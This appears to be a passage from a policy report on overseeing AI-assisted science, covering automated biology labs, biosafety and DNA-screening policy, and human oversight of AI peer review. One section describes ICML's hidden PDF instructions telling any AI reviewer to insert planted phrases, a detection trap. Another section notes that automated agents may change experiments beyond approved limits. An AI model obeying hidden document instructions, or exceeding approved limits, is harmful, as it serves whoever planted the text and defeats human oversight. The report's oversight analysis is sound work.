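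People still built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The laboratory needs someone with expertise on site, even though the person requesting an experiment may not need much. The demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, not living cells or animals. Turner points out that the *Nature* paper doesn't show that novices could do dangerous work with the system, or measure how much it would help them.

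Experiments like these would probably fall outside the draft NIH policy, which covers disease-causing microbes, modified organisms and toxins. If an automated laboratory started handling any of those, a committee would have to get involved, and it could do so at several points.

A committee's earliest chance to act is before the laboratory accepts any requests, when it could decide which organisms and materials the laboratory may stock, and for which kinds of experiment. This is a strong physical control, because an AI agent can't use a microbe the laboratory doesn't have, whatever plan it writes.

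The next opportunity comes when a user makes a request. AutoDNA first runs the instrument code in a simulation, which might catch mistakes such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the machine. Turner stresses that the simulation tests whether the experiment will run, not whether anyone should run it. James Zou, who wrote a commentary in *Nature*, also wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before running them. A screening program could let through requests that clearly belong to an approved class and hold the rest for the safety officer.

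A committee could also set conditions for stopping an experiment. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected in *Nature*'s news coverage that users of such a system are "not in the loop". Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need its own biosafety plan, with steps that a person must authorize and the ability to pause experiments.

Stopping conditions matter because an AI agent changes the experiment as it learns. The draft NIH policy requires approval of any change that could affect the original safety assessment. The Zurich researchers made one change to their Reddit study without telling their ethics committee, but an agent optimizing an experiment may change its procedure after every round. A committee can't approve each change, but it can approve limits in advance, such as a list of organisms, a maximum volume and a containment level, and require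 the agent to stop before exceeding them.

Finally, a committee could inspect the records afterward, as long as it doesn't rely entirely on what the system reports. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, announced dozens of new materials in 2023. Its paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Misidentifying a harmless powder wastes time, but a system that misidentified a microbe could mislead the committee about what is in the laboratory, so someone should test a few samples independently.

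### Whom the rules bind

All of this assumes that a laboratory has a biosafety committee. The United States has no general biosafety law with enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates a list of dangerous microbes and toxins regardless of who holds them. For most other work, the government relies on conditions attached to its grants. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that this leaves gaps in regulation and in the government's knowledge of what private laboratories are doing.

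NIH's draft policy requires an institution that receives any NIH money to apply it to all of its biohazard research, whoever funds the work. A university with one small NIH grant is therefore fully covered, while a well-funded start-up with none is only encouraged to follow the policy.

Remote laboratories make it harder to tell which research is covered. Suppose a company runs an automated laboratory and takes orders over the internet. If a university researcher sends it an experiment, the draft probably applies, because it covers research an institution sponsors as well as research on its premises. If a hobbyist sends the same experiment and the company has no NIH funding, neither needs a committee's approval under the policy. If the laboratory is outside the US, as AutoDNA is, a US customer's institution may be the only party NIH can hold to account.

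Biosafety professionals disagree about whether NIH should try to close this gap. In ABSA International's survey, one commenter argued that oversight should move to agencies with regulatory authority, because NIH's limited reach leaves "large swaths of research without proper oversight". Another wrote that NIH shouldn't regulate what it wouldn't fund. Congress could satisfy both by giving the job to a different agency.

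### Approving classes of experiment in advance

Of the remedies, approving whole classes of experiments in advance saves the most reviewing time. The committee reviews the class once, and after that someone only has to decide whether a new experiment belongs to it. Under the draft, NIH would also publish its decisions to allow lower containment for dangerous microbes, so that one decision could serve many institutions, as a single ethics board can serve many hospitals. One commenter in the ABSA International survey wanted to go further, with a searchable database of research that NIH has already found safe.

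Sorting is the weak point, because applicants could reword a plan until the screening program accepts it as routine, much as they could with an ethics board's proofreading tool. A partial answer, proposed in another survey comment, is a national online tool where researchers enter a microbe's properties and get back a minimum containment level that they can't negotiate. False entries would still get through unless somebody audited a sample.

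Novel organisms can't go through this route. Under the draft, microbes with no established risk classification go to NIH, and the definition of a novel agent mentions organisms made with the help of AI. NIH promises to act on requests to lower containment "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline. If AI systems produce many new designs that people want to build, the longest queue may form at NIH rather than at the local committee.

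### Building the checks into equipment

Equipment can enforce a limit on every experiment without adding to a committee's work. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a White House policy of November 5, 2026 that will require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders for sequences linked to dangerous microbes or toxins and check who their customers are.

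Benchtop DNA synthesizers matter most for automated laboratories, because a laboratory that makes its own DNA never places an order that a supplier could check. Under the policy, these machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening programs, which is better than trusting suppliers' assurances. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

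These checks can stop someone from making a piece of a known dangerous microbe, but they don't show whether a laboratory has working ventilation or trained staff. They apply only to buyers with federal funding. Suppliers that serve both public and private customers may screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to all suppliers and says bills in both chambers would be a starting point.

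### Licenses and certificates

Licensing hazardous work would cover private laboratories directly, but it would require a law and inspectors to enforce it. One safety officer in the ABSA International survey warned against giving a "skeleton staff" thousands of institutions to manage, and federal oversight of ethics boards is an example of that problem.

GovAI makes a narrower proposal, that users show a biosafety certificate or assurance before getting access to sensitive tools, including AI models with high-risk biological abilities. Hobbyists and start-ups would both face this check. It would work only if most providers took part, since a user refused by one company could go to another or download an open model. Honest beginners might also have nobody to certify them, as happened with arXiv's endorsement rule.

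GovAI also wants insurers, investors and funders to consider biosafety standards before they back a laboratory. An insurer can require a start-up to have a safety officer without waiting for Congress, though it has no influence over someone who doesn't buy insurance. For automated laboratories, GovAI recommends containment standards that include when to halt an experiment until someone reviews it.

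### The federal policy on high-risk research

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026) bans federal funding for research that makes a microbe or toxin more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the policy replaces rules built around a limited list of regulated microbes with a judgment about the possible consequences. This judgment can cover unlisted organisms, but it takes more expert time than checking a list.

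Researchers must state in writing whether each proposal for federal life-science funding could fall under the ban. If it might, an institutional review entity of at least five qualified members helps the researcher weigh the risks and write a safety plan. A single national body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if practicable. The review entity checks the project at least once a year. If the work may have crossed into banned research, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours.

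This adds work for people who are already the busiest. The review entity is separate from the biosafety committee, but the government encourages institutions to appoint committee members to it. A small university may have few other people with the right knowledge. The national body can audit up to a quarter of the proposals that researchers said the rules didn't cover, which gives researchers some reason to answer carefully. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over false or missed reports.

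The policy has the same gap as the others. Institutions with federal life-science funding must look for such research even when someone else pays for it, and report it every year. Institutions without that funding are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, though failing to do so could count against them if they later apply for funding. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new law. The policy also does not cover purely computational work, including the use of software to design new organisms, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once someone with federal funding proposes to build the design.

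Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their instructions. Meanwhile, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* keeps a small group of the agency's projects on hold because they might fall under the ban.

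## What makes human oversight meaningful when AI does the first check?

Nearly everyone who wants AI to check research also promises to keep a person in charge. AAAI left every decision on its papers to people, and supporters of AI tools for ethics boards want board members to have the final say. But a person can approve an AI system's recommendation in a few seconds without really reviewing it. For oversight to be meaningful, the person needs the time, competence, information and power to reach a different decision, and somebody has to measure how often they catch the AI's mistakes.

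### Conditions that a journal or board can test

Time is the easiest condition to check. Wu estimates that reviewing an 11-page computer architecture paper takes about a day, and that a member of a major conference's committee reviews about 15 of them. Reviewers for ICLR's 2026 conference had an average of five papers each and two weeks to review them, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025), a summary of a *Nature* report. At Wu's rate, five papers would take half of the working days in those two weeks. A journal's software can record how long an editor keeps a file open before deciding. An editor who confirms 200 AI rejections in an hour spends 18 seconds on each on average, too little to read the abstracts.

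Competence means knowing enough to notice what the AI missed. Verma writes that graduate students, postdocs and junior professors do much of the reviewing, and some of them may hesitate to contradict a confident report. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that AI reviews beat even those of well-paid experts on every measure the two researchers could construct. King and Worthington also cite two comparisons with conflicting results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

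If the AI is the better reader overall, a person who overrules it on a hunch will usually make the decision worse. Reviewers should concentrate on what people still do better, such as noticing omissions and knowing a field's norms. A journal can test whether its reviewers are competent to oversee the AI by checking whether they and the AI together find more errors than the AI alone.

Access to the evidence means seeing the paper, data and code, not just the AI's summary of them. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't find a flaw it leaves out. For an ethics board, the evidence includes the exact instructions that researchers give a chatbot. In the Zurich study, those instructions contained a false claim about consent.

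The power to refuse depends on whether a refusal is binding and what happens to the person who refuses. The Zurich committee could only make recommendations. Authors can also pressure reviewers. During ICLR's 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers for many submissions. ICLR then received reports of threats, harassment and attempts at collusion, and some reviewers felt pressured to change their scores.

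The last condition is measuring how often human reviewers catch the AI's errors. Suppose a journal re-examines a random sample of its AI system's recommendations and finds that 10 percent were wrong. If its editors overrule only 1 percent of all recommendations, they catch at most a tenth of the mistakes. A low overrule rate is alarming only if the AI is often wrong, and a journal can't know that without independently checking some of the AI's recommendations.

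### Over-reliance on automated advice

People often rely on a machine even when they have the time and training to disagree. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed problems that it failed to report and that people without it tended to notice. Some also followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it.

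Expertise reduces the tendency to accept wrong AI suggestions but doesn't remove it. In a 2023 study in the journal *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82 percent and about 45 percent.

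Peer review would lose most of the benefit of a second reader if people relaxed whenever the AI found nothing. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 70 percent of seriously flawed papers and a person working alone catches 50 percent. If they work independently and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 85 percent. If the person reads the AI's report first and relaxes when it finds nothing, she might catch only a tenth of the papers it missed. The total would then fall to 73 percent, though the journal's records would look the same.

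One remedy is to have people judge first. Parra and colleagues would show reviewers the AI's report only after they have written their own and held an initial discussion. This uses up some of the time AI was supposed to save, so it suits papers with more at stake. They would also let AI draft the summary of the reviewers' discussion, which brings back the risk of AI influencing people's judgment when the chairs decide.

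The closest test in real peer review took place at ICML 2026, which had more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers. The organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a rule that banned AI or to one that allowed limited AI help (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The rule had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, though reviews were 5.5 to 7 percent longer under the looser one.

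That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment compared two rules, not two levels of AI use. In an anonymous survey afterward, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, and 36.5 percent of those under the looser rule admitted at least one forbidden use. The two groups may therefore have worked in similar ways. Only 1,486 people answered, less than a tenth of all reviewers, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

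### Reviews that nobody may have written

In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) reports that the detection program Pangram classified 15,899 of about 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21 percent, as entirely AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half. Emi published the figures on the website of Pangram's seller, which benefits from alarm about AI text. Still, if the program wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, only about 76 of the 15,899 would be false alarms.

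A flag shows how a reviewer produced the wording, not whether they read the paper. One reviewer might study the paper for a day, write rough notes and ask a chatbot to turn them into fluent English. Another might upload the PDF and paste the chatbot's answer into the form. The conference allowed AI for polishing text, so the first reviewer may have done little wrong beyond failing to mention it. ICLR reviews written entirely by AI have barely separated good papers from bad ones, so many probably came from people like the second reviewer.

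The chairs who oversee reviewers can also delegate their reading to AI. For *Beyond Detection*, Chakravorti, Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people who had run or helped run AI and human-computer interaction conferences. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI could clarify or organize a review but that people should judge novelty, contribution and acceptance. One warned that committee members can undermine the final decision by using AI to draft the summary for it. Another said chairs now have to check whether reviews are AI-generated, on top of their other work. If AI writes the paper, the reviews and the summary, several people may approve a paper that none of them has read.

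### Papers that don't disclose AI use

Journals mostly rely on authors to say when they used AI. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the rules of 5,114 leading journals. About 70 percent had an AI policy, nearly always one that required disclosure. Another 27 journals banned AI, and two allowed it without disclosure. The researchers also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1 percent, disclosed using AI for writing. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026).

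Disclosure of AI use rose from 0.01 percent of papers in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. For each paper that admitted to using AI in that quarter, He and Bu estimate, roughly 40 had wording that pointed to it. AI use grew equally fast at journals with and without an AI policy. Two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, about what one would expect if the policies made no difference.

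The 0.1 percent figure probably understates how often authors tell journals that they used AI. He and Bu counted statements in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but some journals ask for disclosure in a cover letter or on the submission form, where readers never see it. He and Bu also lacked the dates when journals adopted their policies, so some policies may have been too new to affect the papers. At the *BMJ*'s group of journals, the share of authors disclosing AI use rose from 4.5 percent in April 2024 to 7.3 percent that October, according to a news report reposted on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). Even 7 percent is low, though, since other evidence suggests that AI writing is far more common.

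Authors have several reasons not to disclose that they used AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) reports that many confuse using AI with plagiarism and try to hide it, and that disclosure policies are poorly enforced. Its author owns an editing company and has seen a surge in requests to "de-AI" texts. Authors may also be right to expect a penalty for disclosing. The report on Awesome Capital describes a study of the *JAMA* journals in which manuscripts that disclosed AI were more common among those rejected or withdrawn before review. Weaker authors may use more AI, but editors may also hold the disclosure against a manuscript.

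It is also unclear what authors should report. A reader who dictates papers because of a disability commented under the Times Higher Education article that speech recognition and spellcheckers are AI too. If nearly every paper discloses AI-assisted editing, editors learn nothing from the disclosure. It would be more useful to disclose that an AI agent chose which participants to exclude from the analysis, because reviewers could then check those exclusions.

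### How conferences enforce their rules

ICML used hidden instructions rather than a general detector to catch reviewers who broke its ban on AI use. Reviewers had agreed in advance to one of two rules, and nobody who strongly preferred to use AI had to work under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers placed instructions in each paper's PDF, invisible to a human reader, for any AI system to include two phrases in its review. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Any given pair had less than a one in ten billion chance of being chosen, so a review that contained both phrases had almost certainly come from an AI system that had read the file.

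The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, written by 506 people working under the ban. Staff checked every case by hand. The organizers deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

Agarwal and colleagues say the trap was easy to avoid and reviewers knew about it for almost the whole review period. It mainly caught people who uploaded a paper and pasted the answer. The survey suggests that many more broke the rule in ways the trap couldn't detect. The punishment also fell on co-authors who may have known nothing about the review, and chairs had to find replacement reviewers for some papers. But a rule is much more likely to change behavior if people who break it lose their own paper than if they face no penalty.

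ICLR requires authors to disclose extensive AI use and reviewers who use AI to show their own thinking. In 2026 it rejected papers that used AI extensively without disclosing it, as well as papers confirmed to contain invented references, though authors could appeal. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* now requires anyone who uses AI to write or edit a review to submit the original assessment they wrote themselves and their exchanges with the AI. If a reviewer has AI write the supposed original, or the final review departs substantially from it, ICLR can reject all of the reviewer's own papers.

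ICLR's rule is better than a ban because it requires evidence that a person formed a judgment. Chairs can compare a reviewer's first draft with the AI-edited version to see whether the AI changed the wording or the opinion. But a reviewer can ask a chatbot for a rough, human-sounding first draft, and ICLR would have to rely on detectors to catch this.

Detectors can at least show where a rule is failing. NeurIPS (2026) reported that 273 of 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track got the maximum score from Pangram, an AI-text detector. That score means Pangram found AI text in every section it tested, not that AI wrote every word. With a false alarm rate below 0.1 percent, about one paper would be expected to get that score by chance.

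University presses have taken a softer approach. In November 2026, seven of them, led by the presses of Cambridge and Bristol, launched a University Press Charter, whose signatories promise to put quality above volume and keep human judgment central to the use of AI. AUPresses (2026) counted 138 signatory publishers in 31 countries. The founders' press release on the Society for Scholarly Publishing's website, *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (2026), gave 108 in 26 countries, presumably an earlier count.

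The charter invites signatories to show what they have done, but neither announcement describes an inspection or a penalty. Some founders have more specific rules, such as the University of London Press' *Artificial Intelligence policy*, which tells authors and editors when to disclose AI use. Several British presses also plan talks with funders, universities and policymakers (Albanese, 2026, *Facing Uncertainty, University Press 'Charter' Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing*). Signatories could make the promise testable by publishing how long their editors spend on each decision and how often they overrule an AI system.

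### Random deep audits

A journal can find out how many bad papers it lets through by picking some accepted papers at random and examining them much more closely than usual. An auditor might rerun the code, ask for the raw data and compare it with laboratory records. If a share p of papers is bad, and an audit of a bad paper exposes the problem with probability s, then one audit finds a bad paper with probability p × s. It finds nothing with probability 1 − ps, and n audits all find nothing with probability (1 − ps)ⁿ. Therefore

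chance of finding at least one bad paper = 1 − (1 − ps)ⁿ

If 5 percent of papers are bad and audits never miss, 60 audits have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad paper. If audits catch only half of the bad papers they examine, the chance falls to about 78 percent, and the journal needs 119 audits to get back to 95 percent.

The formula doesn't include the total number of papers, so a journal with 1,000 papers and a conference with 20,000 both need about 60 audits for the same assurance. This makes auditing one of the few checks whose workload need not grow with output. But 60 audits can be a lot of work for a small journal. At 20 hours each, they take 1,200 hours, a fifth of the hypothetical journal's 6,000 reviewing hours. Small journals could share auditors and draw one sample from all their papers.

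A small random audit can show a journal roughly how many of its papers are bad, but it will miss most of the bad ones. If 50 of a journal's 1,000 papers are bad, error-free audits of 60 random papers will find three of them on average and leave 47 undetected. If the 60 audits find nothing, the journal can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of its papers are bad, or fewer than 10 percent if auditors catch only half of the bad papers they check.

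Audits can also deter cheating. If a journal audits 60 of every 1,000 papers and catches half of the bad ones it audits, an author who submits a bad paper has a 3 percent chance of being caught. An author who weighed only the gain against the risk would stop only if the penalty were more than 33 times the gain from publishing. Rejecting the audited paper is far too small a penalty, and someone who needs only one paper from a paper mill may not care about being banned afterward. Journals can raise the chance of catching bad papers by following up each confirmed case, for example by checking other papers that the same editor accepted.

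The sample has to be random because authors and insiders can learn to avoid anything predictable. It should also include papers the AI rejected, to show how many good ones the journal loses.

### Planted errors

The weak point of an audit is that nobody knows s, the chance that the auditor catches a problem. Planting errors gives an estimate. If an auditor finds 10 of 20 planted errors, s is probably between 30 and 70 percent. Finding 50 of 100 narrows the range to between 40 and 60 percent.

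Planted errors can also show whether a reviewer is reading the papers. If a reviewer catches each error independently with probability c, the chance of missing all k errors is (1 − c)ᵏ. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers found about a third of nine planted errors. At that rate, and with the same assumption of independence, a reviewer would miss all nine only about 3 percent of the time, while someone who approved every paper unread would always miss them all. One test paper can therefore raise a strong suspicion, but someone having a bad week may also miss every error, so a journal should test again before drawing conclusions about a person.

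To test oversight of an AI system, the organizers should tamper with the AI's report without changing the paper. They could delete a serious and correct objection, or add a false one. Reviewers have a fair chance of noticing the change if they have read the paper, but almost none if they just trust the report. Giving all the reviewers the paper but only half of them the AI's report would measure how much the report reduces their attention.

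Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. Screeners know about this, and volunteer reviewers should know about planted errors too, or they may feel tricked and quit. The journal also needs the original authors' permission to alter a paper, and has to make sure that the altered copy never affects a decision. If one file in 20 is a test, testing takes 5 percent of reviewing time, which is hard to spare but probably worth it where people mostly confirm what an AI recommends. Testers can only plant the kinds of errors they think of, so a reviewer who scores well may still miss an unfamiliar kind of fraud.

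An ethics board can review the mock study plans that GAO suggested and also compare a random sample of running studies with the plans it approved. Suppose 5 percent of its studies have departed from their plans and a check detects this four times in five. Thirty checks a year would have a 71 percent chance of finding at least one such study in the first year and a 91 percent chance over two years. But some of those departures may already have hurt someone by then, so boards need to check studies early.

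### How the redesigns compare

None of the redesigns meets all five conditions alone.

| Redesign | What it improves at journals | What it leaves unsolved at journals | At ethics boards and biosafety committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on submissions | Time per paper | Whether reviewers catch errors; groups can split papers among members | Little use, because a cap would delay sound studies |
| Submission fees | Time, and money to pay competent reviewers | Whether reviewers catch errors; authors without money | Risky, because a board that depends on fees may find it harder to refuse |
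| AI first review | Time, and access to evidence if each point cites a passage | Over-reliance on the AI | Good for missing documents and contradictions, but people must judge the risks |
| Review after publication | Time for the papers that matter most; evidence open to everyone | Most papers may get no reader | Can't replace approval, because the harm may already have happened |
| Risk tiers | Time and competence where mistakes are costly | Papers sorted into the wrong tier | Already the main method; applicants can describe a study as safer than it is |
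| Random audits and planted errors | A measured catch rate, and access to evidence | Uses scarce expert time | Checks on running studies, and mock plans |

Caps and fees both reduce volume, so a journal that already has one gains less from adding the other. Either one frees time for audits, and fees can also pay for them. AI first review needs audits more than any other redesign, because failures are easy to miss when the process runs smoothly. Journals that use risk tiers need to audit the lowest tier, because nobody else is checking it.

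The invented journal with 2,000 submissions and 6,000 hours of reviewing has enough time for such a combination. Its editors could desk-reject 1,200 papers with an AI's help. The other 800 would each get an AI review and a five-hour human review, taking 4,000 hours. Two people would review each of 60 randomly chosen rejected papers, taking another 600 hours, and auditors would spend 1,200 hours on 60 accepted ones. The total is 5,800 hours. Each reviewed paper would have one human reader instead of two, which is a real loss, but the journal could estimate how many good papers it turns away and how many bad ones it prints. If the results were poor, the journal could reduce the AI's role or raise its own fee to pay for more people.

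Ethics boards and biosafety committees can best combine software and human review by first sorting projects by risk. Software can check that an application is complete, one person can approve routine work within fixed limits, and the full group can spend its meetings on unusual projects. The limits should require work to pause for human review at set points, such as after the first 50 comments of an online experiment or at the first change of organism in an automated laboratory. Random checks would then show whether researchers stay within the limits, but the board or committee also needs the power to suspend studies that don't.
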